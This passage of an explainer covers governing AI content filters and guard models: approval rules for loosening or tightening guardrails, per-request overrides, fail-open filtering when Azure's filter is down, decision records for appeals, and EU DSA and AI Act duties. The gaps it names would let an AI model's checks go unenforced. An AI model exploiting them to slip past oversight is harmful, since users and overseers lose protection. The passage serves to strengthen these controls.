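Inside the customer's company, the controls are lighter. In the current portal, anyone with the role of account owner or higher can configure these settings, which Microsoft now calls guardrails. The owner can't edit Microsoft's default guardrail but can create another and assign it to a model, where it takes effect immediately. The guide's steps don't include a second approver or an expiry date. One person could therefore move the homework tutor from the strictest setting to "high only" in a few minutes, without Microsoft's approval.

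A program can also override the model's assigned guardrail for a single request by naming a different one. This is convenient for a product that serves both children and adults. However, any program that can send requests may also be able to use a lenient guardrail left over from a test, so the owner should delete it when the test ends.

A second reader might catch mistakes as well as abuse. For example, Microsoft's guide advises customers to start with restrictive settings and relax them later, but says to do this by starting with "higher severity thresholds" and adjusting downward. A higher threshold blocks less, so an owner who followed this literally would start with the most lenient setting and make it stricter.

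Some customers have good reasons to loosen a filter. *INFO* (kurtsh, 2026), a blog post about Microsoft 365 Copilot, describes a setting that lets IT administrators adjust harmful-content protection for police, lawyers, social workers and medical staff, whose work can involve criminal evidence or case files. But an IT administrator may not be the best judge of what a social worker should see, so the head of the social work team should approve the change and the administrator should carry it out.

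### Rules that no customer can switch off

A rule belongs in the fixed set if almost no legitimate customer needs to break it and one customer's mistake could do grave harm. Rules against sexual images of children and against instructions for nerve agents qualify, but a rule against insults doesn't.

Even the strongest candidates for a rule that nobody can turn off have exceptions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, but its preamble leaves room for authorities investigating crime and for testers checking whether a system complies. A provider can handle such cases in a separate, supervised system instead of building an off switch into the product everyone uses.

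Fixed rules also need to be kept where customers can't change them. With SingGuard or YuFeng-XGuard, a customer could remove a fixed rule by writing a policy that omits or redefines it. The provider can prevent this by running two checks, one with its own rules and one with the customer's, and blocking any text that fails either check. The extra check requires more computation, but the provider can limit it to a few grave categories.

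### Loosening, tightening and emergencies

Loosening a rule should require more approval than tightening it, because mistakes from loosening are harder to notice. People complain when a product blocks a harmless question, but a user who wanted a harmful answer has no reason to report getting it.

Tightening a rule can also do harm. For example, a rule that blocks every mention of self-harm also blocks messages that give a self-harm helpline number. An organization might reasonably let one person tighten a rule alone, provided someone else reviews the change soon afterwards.

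The wording of an edit often doesn't show whether it loosens or tightens the rules. The pharmacy's new rule, for example, permitted answers about licensed sellers but also prohibited coaching users to mislead a doctor. The operator can instead replay old messages and check which verdicts change. If more messages become allowed than ordinary variation between runs would explain, the edit needs the approval required for loosening, even if its author describes it as a clarification.

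One workable arrangement looks like this (the times are only illustrations):

| Change | Who approves it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening | One policy editor, with a second person reviewing it the next working day | When somebody changes it |
| Loosening | The policy's owner and a person outside the product team | When somebody changes it |
| Emergency tightening | Whoever is on call | After 72 hours, a named person must keep, narrow or withdraw it |
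| Emergency loosening | Two people on call | Automatically after 24 hours |
| Change to a fixed rule | The model provider only | When the provider changes it |

The pharmacy might need to loosen a rule urgently during a drug recall if its guard model starts blocking the warning that customers need to read. That exception should expire automatically, since otherwise everyone may forget it once the recall is over. The pharmacy might also need to tighten a rule urgently in response to a new jailbreak. That change shouldn't expire automatically, because the attack may still be going on, but a temporary block can last for years if nobody has to decide whether to keep it.

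A company of three people can't separate all these roles, but it can still require a second person to approve any change that loosens a rule. It can also have someone outside the company read the list of changes every few months.

### When provider, company and user disagree

Microsoft usually applies the most specific guardrail. A guardrail on a request overrides the one on the model, and an agent's guardrail overrides that of the model it runs on. If a company blocks medium- and high-severity content on a model, and one team builds an agent on it that blocks only high-severity content, medium-severity content gets through in that agent.

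If the strictest setting always applied instead, that team couldn't weaken the company's rule, but a hospital's trauma unit couldn't get an exception either, even if everyone agreed it needed one. It is better for each level to set a range for the level below. The provider might let companies go as far as "high only". The hospital might hold most departments to medium severity and allow the trauma unit the provider's full range. Software can then reject a setting outside the range instead of silently applying it.

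Users should generally be able to make their own filter stricter. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might want to avoid diet advice that the company allows. If a user asks for a looser filter, the software needs evidence from outside the chat. For example, if a user types "I'm a nurse", the software could check for a verified staff account that confirms it.

A company may also want to block things that its users need. A guard model that enforces any written rule can stop a shop's assistant from explaining refund rights or mentioning the regulator. Providers usually limit how far a company can loosen its rules. They could also list content that no company may block, such as emergency numbers and notices that the product has withheld an answer.

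### What a decision record needs for an appeal

Suppose the pharmacy's guard model blocks the answer "Any licensed pharmacy can fill your prescription, including online", and the customer complains. The rule permits this answer, so somebody needs to find out what went wrong. A useful record of the decision might look like this:

```
time              2026-12-05 14:02 UTC
screened          answer 88213
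release           2026-12-05-b
rule              medicine, version 7
model             YuFeng-XGuard 8B, checksum of the weights
label and score   Medicine, 0.61
threshold         0.55
action            blocked, safer answer shown
check completed   yes
human reviewer    none
text kept until   2027-07-05
```

Each line helps the reviewer rule out a different fault. By comparing the text with version 7 of the rule, the reviewer can see that the model misread one of them. If the rule had prohibited the answer, the complaint would be about the rule and should go to its owner. The score was only 0.06 above the threshold, so a slightly higher threshold would have let the answer through, whereas no sensible threshold would have done so with a score of 0.99. The model version lets the reviewer rerun the check on the same weights. The action shows whether the software followed its settings, since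 it may have blocked a text meant for human review.

The reviewer should read the text and the rule before looking at the model's verdict, to avoid being swayed by it.

Companies that use Azure have to build much of this record themselves. For the four harm categories, Microsoft's software returns the severity level and whether it filtered the text. The guide's sample response contains neither the guardrail's name nor the classifier's version. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says the company doesn't store prompts or answers for content filtering, so a customer that keeps no text may have nothing to show a reviewer.

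The line "check completed" matters because Azure lets a request through unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow. The request still succeeds, and only an error message inside the response shows that the check wasn't completed. If the customer doesn't record that message, nobody can later tell an answer that passed the filter from one that was never checked.

Authorized Microsoft employees review some flagged content to monitor for abuse, and they can confirm or correct its classification. Microsoft requires a manager to approve their access. But a pharmacy customer with a blocked question would still need to appeal to the pharmacy.

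### Whether to reopen old decisions

An operator that changes a rule has to decide what to do about verdicts made under the old one. The decision depends on whether the old rule was misapplied or the operator changed its mind.

If the guard model misapplied the rule, the old decisions were wrong from the start, and the operator should correct them for everyone affected, including people who never complained. If the operator later changed the rule, the old decisions were correct at the time, and there is little point in reopening a chat that ended months ago. But a ban or a removed post still hurts someone under a rule the operator no longer supports.

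Suppose an operator restricts posting at 10 strikes and bans an account at 20. A user has 20 strikes, 6 of them from a rule the operator has since dropped. Without those 6, the user has 14, so the operator should lift the ban but keep the posting restriction.

After a rule is tightened, the operator may remove an old post that the new rule prohibits, but it shouldn't add strikes for something that was allowed when the user wrote it. Whoever reviews an appeal therefore needs to decide whether the decision was right under the old rule and whether its effects should continue under the new one.

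### Whether a written explanation shows the reason

Many guard models can write an explanation, but it is weak evidence of why the model gave its verdict and so a poor basis for replying to a complaint. The evidence is especially weak if the explanation comes after the label, as in YuFeng-XGuard. SingGuard's slow mode and gpt-oss-safeguard write out reasoning that can affect the final verdict, but that text may still leave out the deciding factor.

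A reviewer can test an explanation by changing the detail it cites. If the stated reason for blocking an answer is that it names a seller who doesn't ask for a prescription, the reviewer can remove the name and run the check again. If the model still blocks the answer, the explanation is at best incomplete. If the verdict changes, the name probably mattered, though other details may have too.

Explanations are still useful as arguments, because a reviewer can check whether an explanation describes the rule correctly and cites words that appear in the text. CoPE gives only a 0 or 1, and Chakrabarti and colleagues list explanations as future work, so its operators have to write their own. If a person writes "this answer breaks rule B because it tells the user to double a dose", the company can defend that reason regardless of how the model reached its decision.

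### What European law requires

The EU Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most detailed duties on moderation. Its main rules apply to "intermediary services", which carry or store information for other people, and it adds duties for some kinds of service:

| Duty | Services covered | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Terms (Article 14) | All intermediary services | Describe its moderation rules and tools, including automated decisions, and tell users about significant changes |
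| Reports (Article 15) | Intermediary services, except most small companies | Publish yearly figures on moderation, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services, which store users' content | Tell the affected user what it restricted, on what facts and grounds, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision |
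| Complaints (Article 20) | Online platforms, which also spread that content to the public, except most small companies | Accept complaints for at least six months and not decide them by automated means alone |
| Risk assessment, mitigation and audit (Articles 34, 35 and 37) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission designates them | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and pay for independent audits |

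These duties clearly cover a forum that uses a guard model to remove posts, but it is less settled whether they cover chatbots. The DSA defines content moderation as dealing with information that users provide. A blocked prompt fits that definition better than a blocked answer, which the company's own model wrote. A private chat isn't spread to the public, so a chatbot may not count as an online platform. The pharmacy's assistant may fall outside the DSA altogether if it only offers the pharmacy's own information.

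On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that much of ChatGPT's use doesn't involve searching the web. They think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but this is unsettled.

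The designation also doesn't settle whether OpenAI owes a statement of reasons to a user whose prompt it blocks. That duty applies to hosting services, and the DSA leaves whether a search engine is one to case-by-case assessment. The case for owing a statement would be stronger if OpenAI suspended the user's account, because Article 17 expressly covers account suspensions.

The EU AI Act covers AI systems themselves, whoever's content they handle. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and several dates now matter:

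| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate material without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including some used in education and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

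Cobalt, a law firm, stresses that the amendments did not postpone the general start of the transparency duties. These duties don't require a company to tell users which safety rule blocked an answer.

The December 2026 bans (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms the date) cover systems built to produce such material and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it without reasonable safeguards. The European Union's preamble lists prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. If the provider of an image generator let every customer switch off the sexual-content filter, it would need other measures that demonstrably worked. The bans matter less for text-only products because the bans concern images, video, audio and similar material.

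The AI Act also places the provider's legal duties on any company that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the law), and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention weights, so rewriting a runtime rule could qualify even without any training. Providers can reduce the uncertainty by assessing in advance the range of settings that customers may use.

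Most chatbots aren't high-risk. The homework tutor could be, if it evaluates what students have learned, but the high-risk duties wouldn't apply until December 2027. For now, an ordinary chatbot operator has few explicit legal duties to record who changed a safety rule. Keeping records is still wise, since the operator may need them to answer a complaint or show a regulator that its filter worked.

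The Commission will supervise compliance with both laws for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine. It will start with the company's risk assessments and audits under the DSA. It can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

### Published categories and secret thresholds

Companies often publish their categories without saying how strictly they enforce them. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that moderation systems with open categories often set their thresholds using severity data that outsiders cannot see. In the earlier sweep, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the number of flagged messages from 2,880 to 599, and a company could make that change without altering its published policy.

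Microsoft publishes its categories, severity levels and default setting, which is more than most companies disclose. But each customer chooses its own setting, so a person using a chatbot built on Azure can't tell whether it blocks medium-severity content. Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to describe their moderation tools and give notice of significant changes to their terms, but it doesn't expressly require them to disclose thresholds.

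The usual argument for secrecy is that attackers would exploit the details. This is a good reason not to publish texts that barely pass a filter for weapons instructions, but a weaker reason to hide the filter's threshold. Attackers usually can't see the scores of their own messages, and they can already find the boundary by trying many variations. The public also learns little from the threshold alone, since its meaning depends on the model.

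A company could publish the share of messages it blocks in each category, its estimated precision and recall, and a dated list of rule changes, each marked as stricter or looser. The list would show the public when the company had loosened its rules, without helping anyone write a jailbreak. The company could give auditors the exact thresholds and the labeled examples behind them.

Outside researchers may be able to check these figures for the largest services. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that ChatGPT's designation lets vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. Filter thresholds seem to be data of this kind, but researchers may first have to argue that the designation covers the chat function.
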